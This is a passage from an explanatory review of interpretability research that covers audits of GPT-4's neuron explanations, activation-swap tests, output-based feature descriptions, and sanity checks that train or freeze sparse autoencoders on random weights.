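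| Neurons | Random neurons, F1 | Neurons chosen by explanation, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Choosing neurons by explanation rather than at random raises F1 by 0.31 with one neuron but by only 0.04 with 16. Sixteen random neurons also do better than the single neuron GPT-4 chose. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups already contain the most relevant neurons, so adding more helps little. The results for random neurons also suggest that information about a concept is spread so widely that a trained probe can find it almost anywhere.

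The high F1 for 16 random neurons warrants some caution because F1 can overstate performance. If half of the test sentences fit an explanation, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67.

### Swapping activations between sentences

A probe can show that a neuron carries information about years, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, in which they replaced an activation with its value on another input and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

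They illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year and the model should answer with the next one. Suppose that GPT-4 has explained a neuron as responding to years. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a source sentence, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on a base sentence, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Leave everything else to run as usual.
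3. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should be 2001. If it is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

In symbols, the explanation passes on a base sentence b and a source sentence s if

τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

where M(s) is the state of the model on the source sentence, z is the activation of neuron a in that state, M_{a←z}(b) is the state of the model on the base sentence with the neuron fixed at z, and τ reads off the relevant behaviour. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of sentence pairs that pass.

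Swapping activations is a more specific test than switching the neuron off. A model may give a worse answer without a neuron for many reasons, but it is unlikely to answer 2001 unless the swap changed the year it was using. Unlike OpenAI's ablation scoring, the swap test uses only real activations, so simulator errors can't affect it.

The researchers grouped similar explanations under six concepts, which together covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. They wrote two tasks for each concept and checked that GPT-2 XL could do them.

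| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | choose the right tense; tell transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | choose a pronoun of the right gender; recall a politician's position |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | choose the right tense; give the next day |
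| Plural inflection | 0.1% | make a verb agree with its subject; make a pronoun agree with its noun |

For each task, they filled a template with at least 30 different strings and paired the resulting sentences at random to make 256 tests. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations at the tokens that express the concept, such as the name of the country. In later layers, they swapped them at the last token, just before the model answers.

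Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so they swapped groups, from 1% of the neurons under test up to all of them. They compared three ways of choosing the group. The first used GPT-4's explanations and scores, and the second chose neurons at random. The third, which they call token-activation correlation, chose neurons that were strongly active on tokens expressing the concept and weakly active on others.

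Choosing neurons by correlation did far better than choosing them by explanation, which was about level with random choice on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where GPT-4's explanations beat random choice but still fell far short of correlation. For editing GPT-2 XL's knowledge of capitals, picking neurons at random would therefore work about as well as using OpenAI's explanations.

Swapping whole layers did change the answers on every task. The effect was strongest in the first layer. In middle and later layers, it appeared only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so that 20% is still a large group of 1,280.

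### How much the intervention result shows

The correlation method chose neurons by their activations on the test sentences, which GPT-4 had never seen, so the gap between that method and GPT-4's explanations is less informative than it looks. Huang and colleagues expected the method to do well and included it to show how large an effect well-chosen neurons could have. Comparing the explanations with random choice is fairer, and the result is more damaging to them.

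Even that comparison mostly concerns explanations that OpenAI already considered poor. Only about 1,700 neurons had scores of 0.8 or more, an average of roughly 35 per layer across all concepts. The smallest group in the experiment was 1% of a layer, or 64 neurons, so in a typical layer the group chosen for a single concept must have consisted largely of neurons with lower scores. The experiment is good evidence against using the whole file to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence about the best explanations.

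The failure to find a single neuron that changes an answer is also hard to interpret. If hundreds of neurons encode the same year, replacing one leaves the others still encoding the original year, so a neuron could contribute without ever changing the model's top answer. It could also matter for a task that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues accept that there might always be such a task, but argue that each failure should lower confidence in the explanation.

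OpenAI's announcement had already acknowledged that the explanations left out what neurons do, so the intervention doesn't refute a claim by OpenAI. It does show that the omission matters, because a reader might easily assume that the model uses a neuron explained as "years" when it reasons about years. Both tests cover only GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues warn against extending the results directly to newer designs.

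### Whether English and single neurons are the right choice

Huang and colleagues concluded from the audit that English may be a poor medium for explanations. They give the example of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on question marks. Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the similarly vague phrase "related to". The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" might mean pizza toppings, Italian food or both. People can clear up vague language by asking each other what they mean, but readers of OpenAI's 300,000 finished explanations can't.

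The explaining model could be required to use a restricted, more exact form of English, but readers would need training to understand it. Huang and colleagues think an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better. The vagueness of English also affects their own audit, since they had to treat vague explanations as exact to test them. For example, they had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

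OpenAI's closest thing to a reply came from Gao and colleagues, who criticized the 2023 score. Six of them had also worked on the original explanations. In their example, a unit activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an overly broad explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high score. Leo Gao had noticed this problem before the audit, since the credits of the original work by Bills and colleagues name him as the first to notice that explanations were overly broad.

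Gao and colleagues also tried a more formal kind of explanation, using a method called Neuron to Graph. It takes text that activates a unit, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. A computer can efficiently check the resulting token patterns against any amount of text, so precision is easy to measure. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 on one latent, but 0.06 and 0.05 on another. Gao and colleagues concluded that the method captures only very simple patterns. A formal language removes the ambiguity, but so far it has left many units without a usable explanation.

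The other conclusion is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. The interventions support this, since only large groups had clear effects. *Automated Interpretability* also describes evidence from OpenAI. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to match the explanation better, and repeated this. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But they had optimised the directions for that score, so some of the improvement was inevitable.

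Paulo and colleagues also found latents much easier to explain than neurons, even after they kept only the most active neurons to make the comparison fairer. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits, groups of units that together produce a behaviour, are sparse even when described in terms of neurons.

### Descriptions based on what a neuron does

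According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), researchers now test explanations of both neurons and latents on newly written text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), comes closest to repeating the Stanford audit with newer models, though it isn't fully independent because Geiger worked on both. The team tested latents from three models and 2,560 neurons from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions.

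In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses a unit's description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five. For Llama's neurons, descriptions written from top-activating text passed 85.6% of the time. Transluce, a research organisation, had produced several candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. The descriptions it kept passed 89.8% of the time.

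These figures are much higher than an F1 of 0.56, but they come from a far easier test. A useless description would pass about half the time by chance. A good one could pass even if the neuron activated on only one of the five sentences, as long as it stayed off for the others. The results show that newer descriptions are usually roughly right, but they can't show that precision or recall has improved.

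The output test is closer to the Stanford interventions. The researchers raised a unit's activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of text matched the description. For units in the MLP layers, the part of the network that contains the neurons, even the better methods reached only 45–50%, compared with about 66% for latents in the residual stream and 33% for guessing. The Stanford interventions swapped in natural activations instead of raising them artificially, but in both tests it was hard to connect descriptions of neurons with effects on the output.

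Gur-Arieh and colleagues then generated descriptions based on how a unit affects the model's output. One method, VocabProj, multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses most. Another, TokenChange, raises the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini turns either list into a description. Both methods take much less compute than searching a large corpus for text that activates the unit.

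Descriptions from activating text did better on the input test, and those from the output side did better on the output test. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from activating text scored 49.2% on the output test, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the output-side methods VocabProj and TokenChange. Combining all three sources generally did best on both tests.

Combining the input and output descriptions can also reveal a role that neither shows alone. One unit activates mainly on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, which suggests that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the two descriptions for 100 latents that had passed both tests, and judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In another 23%, the two described different aspects of a single role, and in the remaining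 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output descriptions are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and called the output test fairly noisy. Because the descriptions start from lists of tokens, they also work poorly for anything that is hard to put into words, such as a unit that tracks a token's position in the text.

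## Training sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights

Even a good explanation with a high score doesn't show whether the structure in a dictionary comes from the network, the text, or both. If a latent activates on every "Monday", the model may have learned something about Mondays, or the autoencoder may have picked up a common word. One way to tell is to use a null model, a version of the system that should contain nothing learned, which in this case is a network of the same design with random weights. If a method gets equally good results on the trained network and the random one, those results aren't evidence of learning.

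This check became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most for an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' learned weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. These maps had looked convincing largely because they traced the outlines of objects, which does not depend on what the classifier learned.

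Sparse autoencoders are open to a similar objection because dictionary learning doesn't need a neural network. In 1996, Olshausen and Field applied a version of it directly to photographs and got patterns that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Text might also contain enough structure to produce a sensible-looking dictionary on its own.

### Anthropic's test on its one-layer model

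Bricken and colleagues ran this check on their own one-layer model in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their arrangement, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

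The automated scores in the paper's appendix fit this conclusion less well. When Claude wrote and tested explanations for both networks' latents, the median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one.

Single-token latents account for this. Bricken and colleagues classed a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top activation range. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they were purer, responding to the same token even at their weakest activations. Such latents are easy to explain, and their activations are easy to predict. The scoring text may also have favoured these latents. In 20 of the 60 excerpts, the latent's top tokens appeared in unrelated contexts, which penalises explanations that leave out the context. An explanation of a latent that responds to "the" only in mathematical prose can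 fail this way, but a latent that responds to every "nature" can be explained without mentioning context.

Outside the single-token group, latents from the trained network scored higher than those from the shuffled network, which scored about as badly as neurons. The human scores were also higher for the trained network, but the rubric made part of that gap inevitable. Three of its 14 points depended on whether the next tokens a latent promotes fit its interpretation. In a shuffled network the promoted tokens don't fit, so even a perfect single-token latent could get only 11 points, one less than the trained network's median.

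In another test, Claude used the explanations to predict which tokens a latent promotes. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, the level of guessing, for the shuffled one. Shuffled output weights promote tokens at random, so the shuffled network's score was also certain, whatever the autoencoder had found.

These results weaken Anthropic's argument that latents are more interpretable than neurons because they get higher automated scores. The shuffled network's latents had an even higher median score, so a latent can score higher than the neurons without representing anything the model learned. A latent's effect on the output, as with the Arabic latent, is better evidence that it represents a learned feature.

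### Five versions of each Pythia model

A one-layer model can't show what happens in deeper networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol ran a much larger test on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that a network looks up for each token before the first layer.

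| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | original | original |
| Randomised, with embeddings | noise with the mean and variance of each original matrix | noise of the same kind |
| Randomised, without embeddings | noise with the mean and variance of each original matrix | original |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights, before any training | starting values |
| Control | original | fresh noise every time a token occurs |

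The version that keeps its original embeddings isn't a pure null model, because those embeddings were trained. Zhong and Andreas (2024) showed that transformers can learn surprising algorithmic abilities when only the embeddings are trained. In that study, however, the embeddings adapted to the random weights, whereas Heap and colleagues combined existing embeddings with new random weights. The other two randomised versions keep almost nothing from training, apart from the overall scale of the weights in one of them.

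The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for every dimension of the model. That comes to 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. For each autoencoder, they used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 randomly chosen latents and then to perform the fuzzing test. The main score was AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

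On the 70M model, the three randomised versions scored relatively low. The gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models got larger, and on the largest model their scores overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In the three smallest models, scores fell from earlier to later layers, with or without training. Detection scores followed a similar pattern.

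The paper also lists scores for individual latents from the 6.9B model. Sixteen latents from the trained version average an AUROC of 0.85, and 16 from the control average 0.49. In layers 0 to 16, ten latents from the randomised version with original embeddings average 0.83, against 0.92 for ten from the trained version. With so few latents, that gap could easily be chance, especially since van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing scores for individual latents unreliable. The averages over 100 latents are more reliable, each with a standard error of about 0.01, judging by the spread of the listed scores. Their overlap therefore rules out a large advantage for the trained model but not a difference of 0.02.

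The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on two measures of reconstruction: explained variance and the similarity between original and reconstructed activations. The step-0 version differed from the trained model more than the other two randomised versions did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the scale of the weights, and only the other two versions match the trained scale.

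Heap and colleagues got qualitatively the same results on the 70M and 410M models when they trained the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. This addresses a possible objection that the autoencoders were undertrained, since Anthropic used 8 billion samples for its one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues had found that more data made latents sharper. On the 160M model, changing the number of latents or the number active per token didn't alter the ranking of the versions either.

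A further check on the 1B model suggests that the score is part of the problem. The researchers trained autoencoders with only two latents per dimension and four active per token. These explained clearly less of the variance in the activations than the full-sized autoencoders, but their interpretability scores were similar. Heap and colleagues also used AUROC to score latents that are rarely active, which may add to the problem because AUROC hardly penalises overly broad explanations of such latents.

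The experiment is less informative about how latents affect a model's output. One test replaces a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. This makes sense only for the trained model, because a random network predicts text very badly either way. Steering has the same problem, because a random network doesn't produce coherent text to steer.

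### Why random layers can preserve sparse structure

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why random networks did so well, one of which is that the input already has a sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose that the vector entering a layer is a sum of a few feature directions plus some noise:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the feature directions, z is a list of feature strengths that are mostly zero, and ε is noise. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

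Wx = (WD)z + Wε

This has the same form as before. The directions are now the columns of WD and the noise is Wε, but z is unchanged, so the same few features are present on the same tokens. An autoencoder that could find the features before the layer should often find them after it. In the earlier example of three arrows on a sheet of paper, the random matrix stretches and turns the sheet, but there are still three arrows and only one is in use at a time.

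This would fail if W pushed different directions close together, but a large random matrix rarely does. An n × n matrix of independent noise typically changes the cosine of the angle between two given directions by at most about 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of the largest Pythia model.

Token embeddings fit the formula x = Dz exactly, with no noise, if each column of D is one token's embedding and z is 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. This holds whether the embeddings are learned or random, as long as a token gets the same vector each time. Because layers only add to the residual stream, later activations in a random network still contain the identity of the current token, and an autoencoder can reduce its error by giving common tokens their own latents.

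The same reasoning accounts for the control, whose latents a language model can't explain. Its weights are trained, but "Monday" gets a different vector at each occurrence, so no fixed direction stands for the word. A language model can explain the latents when the weights are random but the embeddings are consistent, which suggests that consistent embeddings are enough to get a good fuzzing score. The control doesn't show that trained weights are irrelevant, since they can hardly do anything useful with noise.

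Real layers aren't purely linear, and the researchers also suggest that random layers might amplify sparse structure or even create it. For example, a small network might compute W₂h, where h is a list of hidden activations after ReLU. This already has the form Dz, with W₂ as the dictionary and h as the list of strengths. With random weights and inputs centred on zero, roughly half the entries of h are zero, so the output has some sparse structure even if the input has none.

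Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features present at a time, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At the same level of explained variance, autoencoders described the first dataset much more sparsely than the noise. When the researchers passed both datasets through a random two-layer network, most of this difference disappeared, and both outputs were fairly sparse. They repeated the comparison with GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. Both the word vectors and matching noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

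The second hypothesis helps explain the reconstruction results, but it explains the interpretability scores less convincingly, because there is no particular reason to expect structure that a random layer creates from noise to match anything a person could describe. Some of the reconstruction results don't fit either. Heap and colleagues would have expected noise to become easier to reconstruct as it passed through successive layers, but in the Pythia control the error tended to rise. That network has trained weights, so this isn't a direct test of what random layers do. The researchers leave open which mechanism is responsible.

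### Counting the tokens behind each latent

If random networks mostly produce latents for individual tokens, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent should help to tell the networks apart. Heap and colleagues used the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens:

H = − Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in the excerpts that activate the latent most. H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads more evenly over different tokens. The paper's values for individual latents are all below 1, so the researchers apparently rescaled them.

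Entropy separated the networks much better than the fuzzing scores did. In the trained models, it rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised versions it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. The control had high entropy throughout. A few latents from the 6.9B model show the range:

| Version | Layer | What the latent activates on | Entropy | Fuzzing AUROC |
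|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | the word "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained | 16 | numbers in addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 20 | parts of names, as in "Dunham" and "Jolie" | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Randomised, without embeddings | 4 | "scar", as in "scarred" and "Oscar" | 0.347 | 0.620 |
| Randomised, without embeddings | 12 | the word "hand" | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Randomised, without embeddings | 16 | the word "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
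| Control | 12 | no obvious pattern | 0.646 | 0.525 |

The random networks' latents often respond to a word regardless of its meaning. One from the step-0 version activates on "trainers" whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a randomised version, activates on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company.

An automated explanation can make such a latent sound more meaningful than it is. Llama described the "hand" latent as responding to "physical body parts or objects held in the hand", with an implication of direct human action, but three of the five excerpts shown for it contain the phrase "on the other hand". The explanation still scored 0.917, probably because a model given a sentence with "hand" marked will usually classify the word as matching the description.

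Across the randomised versions, latents that activated on a wider variety of tokens tended to have lower fuzzing scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents that activated on a wide variety of tokens and still scored highly, such as the one for names. Heap and colleagues take these to be the more complex semantic features that only a trained network produces. They can't be identified from an average score, because a latent for names and a latent for "record" can have similar scores.

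Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure abstractness. The control's latents, for example, have high entropy because they activate on many tokens, but for no apparent reason. Latents with low entropy can also depend on more than the token itself. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Each would have an entropy near zero, even though identifying the context takes more than recognising the word. Entropy may therefore understate how much of a trained model's dictionary reflects learning.

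### What the result shows about earlier claims

Heap and colleagues write that automated scores in Anthropic's experiment effectively distinguished trained from random one-layer models. They suggest that model size explains why their own results differ, because they also saw a gap between trained and random networks in small models and found that it narrowed in large ones. But the main automated score in Anthropic's appendix favoured the random network. The human scores, the predictions about output and the comparison without single-token latents favoured the trained one. Most importantly, the two experiments agree that a random network can get a high average automated score because it has many latents for single tokens.

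Dictionary size may explain the narrowing gap. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the autoencoder for the 70M model had too few latents to give each token its own, while the one for the 6.9B model had five times as many as it needed to do so. But dictionary size probably isn't the full explanation, because the versions kept their relative order when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents on the 160M model.

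The first version of the paper appeared in January 2025 under a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A thread on the online forum LessWrong, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, later compared the finding to a well-known brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis, without the proper statistical correction, found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. One commenter, summarising replies from interpretability researchers, said that the results were valid but that the scoring pipeline partly explained them. Another pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023, and that the examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-token latents.

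LessWrong users also discussed an informal check that compares dictionaries directly. It matches each direction in one dictionary with the most similar direction in the other, then averages the similarities. The average was above 0.95 for two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds. It was below 0.3 for one dictionary from a trained model and one from a randomised model, though the researcher gave this second figure from memory. The low figure is weak evidence that the dictionaries contain different concepts, because randomising a network also changes the directions in which it stores them. Two dictionaries could both have a latent for "Monday" and still have a low average similarity.

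Heap and colleagues made more modest claims in the later version, published at ICLR in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They had originally concluded that latents from random and trained models are "approximately equally interpretable" as measured by automated scores. In the later abstract, they say that scores and reconstruction measures are similar "in many settings", and they call the usual measures "useful but insufficient proxies". The new title also identifies the measures as the problem, while the old one seemed to be about autoencoders in general. This is a fairer description of the evidence, because entropy did separate the networks.

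The researchers write that some latents in trained models clearly arise from learned computation. They also allow that a random network may carry out a simple computation by preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, in which case an autoencoder trained on it might be interpreting that computation correctly. They claim that a high average score doesn't show whether an autoencoder has found learned computation or this simpler kind.

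The paper recommends that researchers routinely run the same tests on randomised models. This takes about as much computing as repeating the original experiment. The paper's own requirements were modest, at about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of the 6.9B model and about an hour for each version of the 70M model. A company that trains an autoencoder on its largest model would need far more computing, but it could run the comparison on a smaller model or a single layer.

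Other researchers have looked for similar weaknesses without randomising the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing autoencoders. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of the measures, and that the others are noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than the field had assumed.

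### A clearer result from board games

Sparse autoencoders have clearly worked better on trained networks than on random ones in at least one setting. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained them on language models that had learned to play board games from written lists of moves. Heap and colleagues report that these autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from chess games considerably better when the underlying model was trained than when its weights were random.

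Heap and colleagues think the difference comes from the data. Most concepts in language come up rarely, and a rare word such as "serendipitous" is closely tied to a particular meaning. Sparse structure in the text is therefore likely to match something a person would recognise, even in a random network. They argue that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the same way.

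The choice of measure probably also matters. Karvonen and colleagues could check latents against the actual board position instead of relying on a language model's explanation. The position also isn't written in any single token. A list of moves may show a knight moving to a square, but whether it is still there 20 moves later depends on every move since. A latent that only recognises the current token can't track this, so random networks lose the advantage they have on fuzzing.

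## Freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values

Training an autoencoder on a random language model shows whether a good score depends on what the language model has learned. To test whether the score depends on what the autoencoder has learned, Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues used a trained language model and fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values. They trained the other weights as usual and compared the result with an ordinary autoencoder. They released the paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in February 2026 and later revised it.

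They also ran a test on artificial data instead of a language model. With artificial data, researchers choose the features themselves and can count how many the autoencoder finds. Nobody can check a dictionary this way for a real model, because nobody has a full list of the model's features.

### Looking for 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated each one as a feature. They then built artificial activation vectors as sums of a few features:

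x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength, a random positive number. Each sample contains 20 features on average. In one version of the test, every feature is equally common. In the other, the most common features appear in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers expect in language models.

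The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine between its direction and the closest decoder direction was at least 0.8, where 1 means the two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

The researchers tested four designs. One was TopK, which OpenAI used on GPT-4. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so some samples can have more than others. JumpReLU switches each latent off below its own learned threshold. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the first latents must produce a usable reconstruction by themselves.

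| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered three of the 3,200 features when all the features were equally common, yet explained 67% of the variance. When some features were more common than others, they explained 71%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

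Rough arithmetic, not from the paper, helps explain how a reconstruction can be good when nearly all the directions are wrong. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector. Subtracting the right multiple of that direction removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. If 20 such steps each removed the same share of what remained, only about 8% would be left. So an autoencoder with enough directions can explain most of the variance even if none of them matches a feature.

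The TopK result complicates the paper's original conclusion. In the first version of the abstract, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders recover only 9% of the true features, and TopK's much better results appeared in an appendix. TopK found nearly every feature when all were equally common, though it differs from BatchTopK only in applying its limit to each sample instead of the whole batch. A sparse autoencoder can therefore recover these features, and the other designs probably failed more because of how they train than because of a general limit of sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable on this kind of data.

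The test also says little about Anthropic's dictionaries. It doesn't include Anthropic's ReLU design, and the design that did best is OpenAI's.

### A larger artificial test

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their test occur independently, unlike features in real networks. They argue that adding dependencies is unlikely to help autoencoders that already fail without them, and that it is unclear how to model dependencies without arbitrary assumptions.

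Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, criticise the field's usual synthetic tests as too small, too unrealistic and too unstandardised to be meaningful. They don't name Korznikov and colleagues' test, and their examples include experiments with fewer than ten features. Their own benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Most features belong to hierarchies, where one feature can be present only if another is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". They recommend an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, because they assume that dictionaries for real language models are also too small.

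The two tests differ greatly in how much the features overlap. In SynthSAEBench, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, ignoring sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have a similar overlap if it represented a billion features. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average works out at roughly 0.36. Korznikov and colleagues' test may therefore be harder for an autoencoder, in this respect, than any language model.

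In the revised version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent, then averaged over all features.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Average cosine, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Average cosine, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
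| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again did best, and the other designs again reconstructed their inputs fairly well but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka came last here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best of their five designs at recovering features. They didn't test plain TopK, and they used a different score, which pairs each latent with a different feature. They tried between 15 and 45 active latents and noticed that Matryoshka did worse at the low end of that range, apparently because many latents were dead. Since two teams ranked the same design first and last on the same data, the share of features it recovers in one experiment is weak evidence about the design.

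More importantly, the teams agree that explained variance is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested a design called Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, choosing the best match for what remains to be explained. It had the best reconstructions of the five designs but recovered features poorly. When the researchers made the features overlap more, its reconstructions improved but its feature recovery got worse. Even Matryoshka, their best design, peaked at an F1 of 0.88 for detecting when a feature is present, compared with 0.97 for linear probes. They attribute the gap to the designs and their training, since the features in this benchmark really are directions.

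TopK's success on artificial data doesn't guarantee that its latents are reliable in a language model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked whether latents stayed active when a text was paraphrased. For rarely active latents, the average probability of staying active fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as k rose from 32 to 128, while reconstructions improved.

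### Three partly random autoencoders

The main experiment used activations from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with 32 latents per dimension of the model, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. The encoder trains as usual.
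- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The encoder again trains as usual.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder's weights keep their random starting values, so each latent responds to a random mixture of the model's activations. Only the thresholds and the decoder train.

Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if full training finds meaningful features, it should clearly beat all three. They compared the versions on four measures. The first was explained variance. The second was an explanation score, for which GPT-4o mini explained 200 randomly chosen latents in each autoencoder. The score is the accuracy of a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random excerpts per latent.

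Sparse probing, the third measure, tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as French text. For each concept, the researchers use labelled examples to find the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. They then train a simple classifier on the best latent, or the best five, and measure its accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. The examples cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.

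The fourth measure, RAVEL, tests whether latents can change one fact in the model without changing others. Four of the five Stanford researchers who audited OpenAI's neuron explanations helped to create it, and it uses a similar kind of swap. Suppose the goal is to move Paris to Japan:

1. Run the autoencoder on the model's activations for "Paris" and for "Tokyo".
2. Replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A training procedure decides which latents to swap.
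3. Turn the result back into model activations with the decoder, and let the model continue.

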